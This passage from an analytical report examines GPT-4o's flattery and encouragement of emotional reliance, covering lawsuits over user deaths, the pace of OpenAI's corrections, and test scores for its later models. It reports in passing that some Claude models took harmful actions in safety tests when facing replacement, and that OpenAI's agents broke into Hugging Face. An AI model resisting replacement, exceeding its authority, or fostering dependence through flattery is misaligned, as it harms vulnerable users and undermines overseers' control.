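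The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to go forward and left open whether a chatbot is a product. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

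Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge distinguished harm caused by a platform's features from harm caused by other people's posts, for which federal law largely protects the companies. This distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because ChatGPT's flattery exists only in the sentences it writes, while a jury can consider a social media feed's features separately from the posts.

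Another ruling may explain why no one has sued over attachment alone. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company had caused addiction, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Under such a rule, a person who gave up her friends for GPT-4o but had no physical injury might have no case. The suits therefore tend to involve death, injury or psychosis, and leave out most of what OpenAI calls emotional reliance.

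### When the harm occurred and what OpenAI knew

The table sets some of the alleged harms beside what was happening at OpenAI.

| Date | In the lawsuits | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | ChatGPT discusses suicide with Adam Raine, according to his parents | |
| March 2025 | | Leaders receive emails from users who feel uniquely understood, and the study of heavy users appears |
| April 2025 | Raine dies on 11 April | The company releases the flattering update on 24–25 April and soon begins withdrawing it |
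| May 2025 | Nelson dies | The company admits that it had not focused on personal advice |
| August 2025 | Soelberg kills his mother and himself, and the Raines sue | The company acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or dependency, replaces it, then restores it for subscribers |
| February 2026 | Wan dies, probably on 12 February | The company retires GPT-4o on 13 February |
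| April 2026 | Habib dies | |

Whether a harm came before or after OpenAI recognised the problem depends on whether recognition is dated to the emails of March 2025 or to the company's public acknowledgement in August 2025 that GPT-4o could miss dependency. Every death in the table came after the emails, and so did the harms in the eight original cases, which the petition dates to April 2025 or later. Raine and Nelson died before the public acknowledgement, and Wan died about six months after it.

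The March date is limited evidence against OpenAI. Someone reading those grandiose emails would not necessarily have thought of a 16-year-old in danger. OpenAI also had only three or four weeks before Raine's death, which was very little time to redesign anything. Timing is a weaker defense in Wan's case, because by then the company had published its own estimates of how many users showed signs of attachment and had a newer model ready.

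The clustering after March 2025 may also partly reflect how lawyers choose cases. OpenAI admitted in May that the April update had been a mistake, which made harms from that spring easier to plead. ChatGPT also had many more users in 2025 than a year earlier. An absence of suits over 2024 doesn't show that GPT-4o was harmless then.

Users emailed complaints to OpenAI about five months before the Raines filed the first of these lawsuits against the company. It isn't publicly known whether any of the families wrote to OpenAI before they hired lawyers, and many learned about the conversations too late to do so. Habib's family says that he raised suicide directly with ChatGPT 23 days before he died, while his mother slept in the same house.

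OpenAI may not have needed a complaint to learn of the problem, since the conversations were already on its servers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators were not yet searching for signs of self-harm in early 2025, but the Raines say its software flagged Adam's messages. Both could be true if the software scored messages and nobody looked at the scores. In that case, OpenAI could detect the problem but had no procedure for acting on the warnings.

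An earlier lawsuit against another company was also a warning. In October 2024, five months before the emails, the lawyers who later brought the November suits sued Character.AI over a user's death, in what they call the first wrongful-death case against an AI company. OpenAI could have thought the case irrelevant because Character.AI offered companions and ChatGPT was a general assistant, despite the warning in OpenAI's own system card.

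### Why the cases do not give a rate

The number of lawsuits depends on how many people ChatGPT harmed and on how many families found the conversations, thought of suing and persuaded a lawyer to take the case. Twelve suits would represent 120 harmed users if one case in ten led to a suit, and 120,000 if one in ten thousand did. In November 2025 the lawyers said they were investigating dozens of other possible claims, which suggests that their own time partly limited the number of suits.

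Nor can deaths among ChatGPT's users show by themselves that it was dangerous. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is roughly the world average. Among 700 million weekly users, that would be

700,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 70,000 deaths a year,

or about 190 a day, if ChatGPT had no effect at all. If it raised the rate by 1%, there would be 700 more deaths a year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 700 fewer. Lawsuits could look much the same in either case, because nobody sues over a death that a chatbot prevented.

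A single case can still show what GPT-4o was capable of saying to someone in danger, and a developer can write a test from it without knowing how often the model said such things. To show that the replies changed what the person did, the plaintiffs need some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Nelson's parents offer a rough comparison. They say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and began to do so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Comparing the same person's chats with both models removes many differences, though he may also have learned to ask more effectively.

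Even unedited transcripts are incomplete evidence. They record what a user typed but can leave out a quarrel at school, a change of medicine or a friend who stopped calling. OpenAI objects to selective quotation, but its count of 100 referrals also leaves out the surrounding conversation. A court can order both sides to produce the full chat records and can hear from people who knew the user.

The litigation can also make OpenAI hand over evidence that outsiders have never seen. In their petition to San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers said they expected to question at least 20 company employees under oath and collect terabytes of documents. Those documents could show what the monitoring software flagged and who received the results. They could also show whether OpenAI still has the exact versions of GPT-4o that these users talked with. Experts would need those versions to test how a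 safer one would have replied. Much of this evidence may stay confidential, and a settlement could end the process before any of it came out at trial.

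## How long the correction took and what stood in its way

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering April 2025 update four days after its release began. The company's response to emotional reliance took months, or more than a year if counted from the company's own warning.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the flattering update begins, 24 April 2025 | Withdrawal begins, 28 April 2025 | 4 |
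| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default, 7 August 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 to handle distress and reliance better, 3 October 2025 | 57 |
| First removal of GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | Final retirement, 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| OpenAI and MIT publish their study of heavy users, 21 March 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 196 |
| System card warns of emotional reliance, 8 August 2024 | OpenAI first publishes an estimate of its prevalence, 27 October 2025 | 445 |
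| Release of GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | The same estimate | 532 |

The 196 days from March to October 2025 are probably the fairest measure of the delay. By March OpenAI had evidence about its heaviest users, and the October retraining of GPT-5 was its first large model change supported by a published test of emotional reliance. The four-day figure understates the delay because the version OpenAI restored also flattered users, though more mildly, and GPT-4o stayed the default for another 101 days. The 445-day figure overstates it because it runs until OpenAI published the estimate, more than three weeks after it had retrained GPT-5.

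OpenAI acted too late if it had to act before the problem could reach many people, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by the spring of 2025. If it only had to act before the next generation of models, whether it acted in time depends on how GPT-5 behaved when it replaced GPT-4o.

### Why flattery was easier to correct

OpenAI did not need to know why the model flattered people, or how many it had affected, before it withdrew the April update. It had an older version ready, and the people complaining wanted the new one removed.

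OpenAI did not always need complaints to act. According to its release notes, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The company could act quickly because it was already measuring the problem and had a previous version to restore.

People had grown attached to GPT-4o over many versions, so OpenAI had no earlier version that it knew to be safe from emotional reliance. It also had to build a way to measure that reliance. OpenAI describes five steps: define the possible harms, begin to measure them, have outside experts check the definitions, change the model and the product, and measure again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians helped over several months. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated answers from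 different models.

That work was bound to take time, but OpenAI decided when to start it. If the company had started in August 2024, when it called for further study of emotional reliance, it could have spent eleven months on the work and still finished before GPT-5 came out.

### Break reminders and routing

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that by 26 August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI's safety researchers had tried and failed to get this idea adopted that spring. OpenAI has not published results showing whether the reminders shorten sessions or leave users better off. Because the reminders appear only in very long sessions, a widower who talks with ChatGPT for 20 minutes every night would never see one.

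The break reminders may also lead to safer answers if users start a new conversation when they return. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its safety training can weaken as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT might give a suicidal user a helpline number at first but, many messages later, an answer that breaks its rules.

In September 2025 OpenAI began automatically routing some messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. Wu dates the announcement to 2 September, but many users noticed only later that month, when GPT-4o's replies seemed to change in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system decided separately for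 each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Routing let OpenAI protect people who had chosen GPT-4o without taking the model away from them. But many of them valued GPT-4o most for emotional conversations, and OpenAI now sometimes sent those to another model. OpenAI also described the system mainly as a response to acute distress, so it may miss a person who is slowly giving up friends for a chatbot but never sounds distressed.

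Later test results suggest that routing brought only a moderate improvement at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares several models on deliberately difficult conversations. On emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 Instant, the fast model that handled everyday chats, followed OpenAI's rules 69% of the time, and the reasoning model did so 81% of the time. In conversations with signs of delusion or mania, the figures were 25% and 47%, so even the reasoning model, which may be the one that received the sensitive messages in September, failed more than half the time. OpenAI did not publish a score for GPT-4o, so the gain for people who had selected that model is unknown.

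### Did GPT-5 arrive corrected?

In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy reliance and reducing sycophancy. It gave a figure only for mental health emergencies, in which GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it did not yet have the test it later used to judge emotional reliance. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when OpenAI ran that test on the August model after the launch, the model failed in about half of the difficult conversations. GPT-5 may still have been better than GPT-4o from the start, but OpenAI had only partly corrected the problem when it presented GPT-5 to the public as an improvement on reliance.

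The retrained model, GPT-5 Instant, had improved enough that OpenAI began that same day to send it conversations with signs of acute distress. Those conversations had been going to reasoning models, which were slower to answer. Later that month OpenAI added a Model Spec section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them reliant on the chatbot, even when they see it as a companion.

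In an example OpenAI published of the behaviour it wanted, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there to add to the good things people give them, "not replace them". It encourages other relationships, but it also tells the user that it is available at any time and ends with a question that invites them to continue. The example shows how hard it is to discourage dependence through a chatbot that is always available.

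### What OpenAI's own tests can prove

Part of the rise from 50.7% for the August version to 97.6% for the October one could come from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. It built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose two chatbots each fail at random in 10% of conversations. If a tester gives the second chatbot 1,000 conversations in which the first failed, the second will fail in only about 100. It will score about 90% where the first scored zero, although neither chatbot is better. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, because the August model passed about half the cases, but the effect would still favour any newer model.

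The results from ordinary use are more convincing on this point because OpenAI did not select those conversations for being difficult. It estimated that in ordinary use the update reduced replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80%.

The test scores are unstable. OpenAI gave the August model 50.7% and then, sixteen days later, 68.8%, presumably because it had revised the test, as it had warned it might. The relative improvement was much steadier, with the October model failing about 95% less often than the August one in both sets of scores.

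OpenAI used the same kind of written guide to train the model and to judge its replies, which another language model graded. If the guide leaves out a way of encouraging dependence, both the training and the test will miss it.

The clinicians provided a partly separate check. They found 42% fewer undesired answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, a much smaller improvement than the automated test recorded, even though the comparison was with an older model. Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the clinicians.

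Suppose that each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two of them will then agree on

0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

of answers, about as often as OpenAI's clinicians did (71% to 77%). If a share *p* of the answers is really undesired, the clinicians will mark

0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.7*p*

as undesired. A real fall from 40% to 14% would then appear as a fall from 43% to about 25%, or 42%. On these invented numbers, the true improvement would be 65%. But this assumes that every answer is really either good or bad, and some of the disagreement may exist because experts have different views of what a lonely person needs to hear.

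There are few independent checks on OpenAI's tests. The results from Keeman and Keeman's script about the lonely retiree weakly support OpenAI's findings, and no known independent study followed attached users from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

### Results for the models of 2026

By May 2026, OpenAI had moved to a more demanding test because newer models were scoring close to the maximum on older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a simulated user that responds to what the chatbot writes and tries to draw out bad behaviour over a long conversation. The test marks every reply, whereas the earlier tests marked only the final one. OpenAI used the test again in *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models it introduced that August.

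The table shows the share of replies on emotional reliance that followed OpenAI's rules. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | October 2025 test | November 2025 test | May 2026 test | August 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 50.7% | 68.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 97.6% | 98.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 94.5% | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 99.2% | – |
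| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | – | – | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | – | – | – | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | – | – | – | 96.1% |

Later models have scored well above the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but they have not improved steadily. GPT-5.1 failed about four times as often as the October model before it. GPT-5.5's score dropped at launch and recovered after updates, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lower. OpenAI says the drop at GPT-5.5's launch was not statistically significant and that GPT-5.6 Sol was largely comparable to its predecessor on these tests, except for self-harm, where it was significantly worse.

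A small difference in how often a chatbot follows the rules can matter in a long conversation. If failures were independent, a chatbot that follows the rules in 98.9% of replies would break them at least once in 20% of conversations with 20 replies. If it followed them in 96.1% of replies, it would break them at least once in 55% of those conversations. Ordinary users are far less provocative than the simulated ones, so these percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in ChatGPT.

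OpenAI also checked for undesirable replies in live trials before launching GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw no increase. This is more reassuring the larger the trials were, because such replies are rare. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured, a trial with 10,000 replies would be expected to contain about one undesirable reply for GPT-5.2 and about three for GPT-5.4. OpenAI could easily mistake that difference for chance.

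The newest generation has brought no clear change for adults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the family, showed no statistically significant difference from their predecessors in the simulated conversations. Astra, the most capable model in the family, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI trains its models to refuse romantic roleplay with these users and not to present themselves to them as a substitute for real relationships.

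In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz noticed that GPT 5.5 had not improved on mental health and related measures. He also pointed out that the tests measure only whether the chatbot violated OpenAI's policy. A user could become more dependent over a year even if every reply passed.

### When users oppose the correction

Many of the people most attached to GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to undo the correction, whereas users normally help a developer fix a fault because they want it gone. OpenAI restored the model for subscribers within days, so those who depended on it could keep choosing it for six months after casual users moved to GPT-5 in August 2025. The only protections added for these subscribers were routing and break reminders.

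OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to attached users. Wu cites estimates by Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached a record $20.3 million that month. Those figures don't show how much revenue attached users brought in a year later, but OpenAI restored the model only to paying users. The cost of running an extra model for hundreds of millions of free users could also explain that decision.

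In late August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks. This is hard to reconcile with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that the rate at which people returned had become an important measure inside the company that spring. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as promises that the user would "never believe" what came next. This suggests that it is hard to stop a chatbot from encouraging engagement, even when the company wants to. The update came 13 days after OpenAI announced the model, so the company again quickly corrected a fault that anyone could see in a single reply.

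Commercial pressure does not explain everything OpenAI did. The company introduced routing even though subscribers objected, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 while the campaign to save the model was still going. It may also have thought that restoring GPT-4o was the kinder choice. The people asking for the model knew their own lives better than the company did, and some of them were probably right that it helped them.

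### Would a gentler withdrawal have worked better?

Wu and the campaigners argue that notice, a choice of models and a gradual transition would have spared users much of the distress. OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default on 7 August and left GPT-4o in the menu. Most people use the default, so they would still have changed models that day, and those who were attached to GPT-4o would have had time to adjust.

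OpenAI ended up with almost this arrangement for subscribers five days later. The sudden removal therefore frightened them while giving them hardly any extra protection. It also showed them that a protest could bring a model back, which may have made the next retirement harder. The removal lasted only for free users, and nobody has published evidence on whether it left them better off.

The final retirement came with fifteen days' notice, making it a partial test of the gentler approach. Posting under #keep4o still rose above its August peak, so the notice did not satisfy the committed campaigners and may even have given them time to organise. But the February protest can't show how much individual users suffered, or whether they would have suffered more without notice.

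Results from Do and colleagues on other companion services suggest that practical help may matter more than notice alone. A gradual withdrawal might therefore have combined a new default, continued access for existing users, help moving their material, and routing for messages that showed signs of danger, though the campaigners would still have disliked the routing.

Anyone the model was harming could also keep using it for the 190 days between the two removals. OpenAI could have reduced that harm by having its routing and retraining ready before it announced the change, but in August 2025 it was still building both.

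### What became of the promises of May 2025

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat a model's personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release, and promised to announce even subtle changes and explain each update's known limitations.

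It has kept part of this. Its standard safety tests now include emotional reliance, and it publishes the results, including unfavourable ones.

It is much less clear that a bad result can stop a launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its prepared tests showed that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. An early live trial also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI called the decline slight, launched the model and promised to investigate. The decision was defensible because the new model was still far better than the August version. GPT-5.1 was also more conversational, partly in response to feedback from people who missed GPT-4o. Critics had feared that a friendlier model would do worse on emotional reliance, but one comparison can't show that the friendlier manner caused the decline.

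These safety reports give no score below which OpenAI would hold back a model for encouraging reliance, and no launch is known to have been stopped for that reason. Astra did have to pass new "blocking" evaluations of its behaviour before employees could use it widely, but OpenAI introduced those after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and they mainly guard against a system exceeding its authority.

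It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its other promises. Its release notes from June 2025 to August 2026 do not mention the opt-in alpha phase it promised, although it could have run one without announcing it there. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, but its reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 include no sycophancy score.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. It removed GPT-4o without notice 97 days after promising to tell users about changes. In 2026 it announced adjustments to tone, such as making GPT-5.2 more conversational in January and more measured in February, but its release notes for those changes list no known limitations. It also reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January, but first mentioned this in a release note dated 4 February.

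OpenAI has also begun to replace models faster. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it, and moved existing conversations to newer models. Faster replacement gives people less time to bond with one version, so each loss may hurt less. But it also gives researchers less time to discover how a version affects people over several months, and users may become attached to ChatGPT as a whole instead.

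### How Anthropic retires its models

Between GPT-4o's two removals, OpenAI's rival Anthropic adopted a formal policy on retiring models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides even when its replacement is clearly more capable. One of the company's concerns was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in safety tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

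In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom quotes Anthropic's central promise to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The company also says it will interview each model about its own retirement and publish a report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that much more was needed to preserve some form of access.

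Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that retiring a model is a loss for users who value it, limits research, and may pose risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves.

Keeping a retired model's weights does little immediate good for a grieving user. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still tells customers to move to a recommended replacement, and says only that the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Anthropic retires models because the expense of running them grows roughly in proportion to their number. But a company that has kept the weights can reverse a mistaken retirement and let researchers test an old model after evidence of harm emerges. For GPT-4o, such tests would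 require the later versions that ChatGPT's users knew, which OpenAI never released as dated copies.
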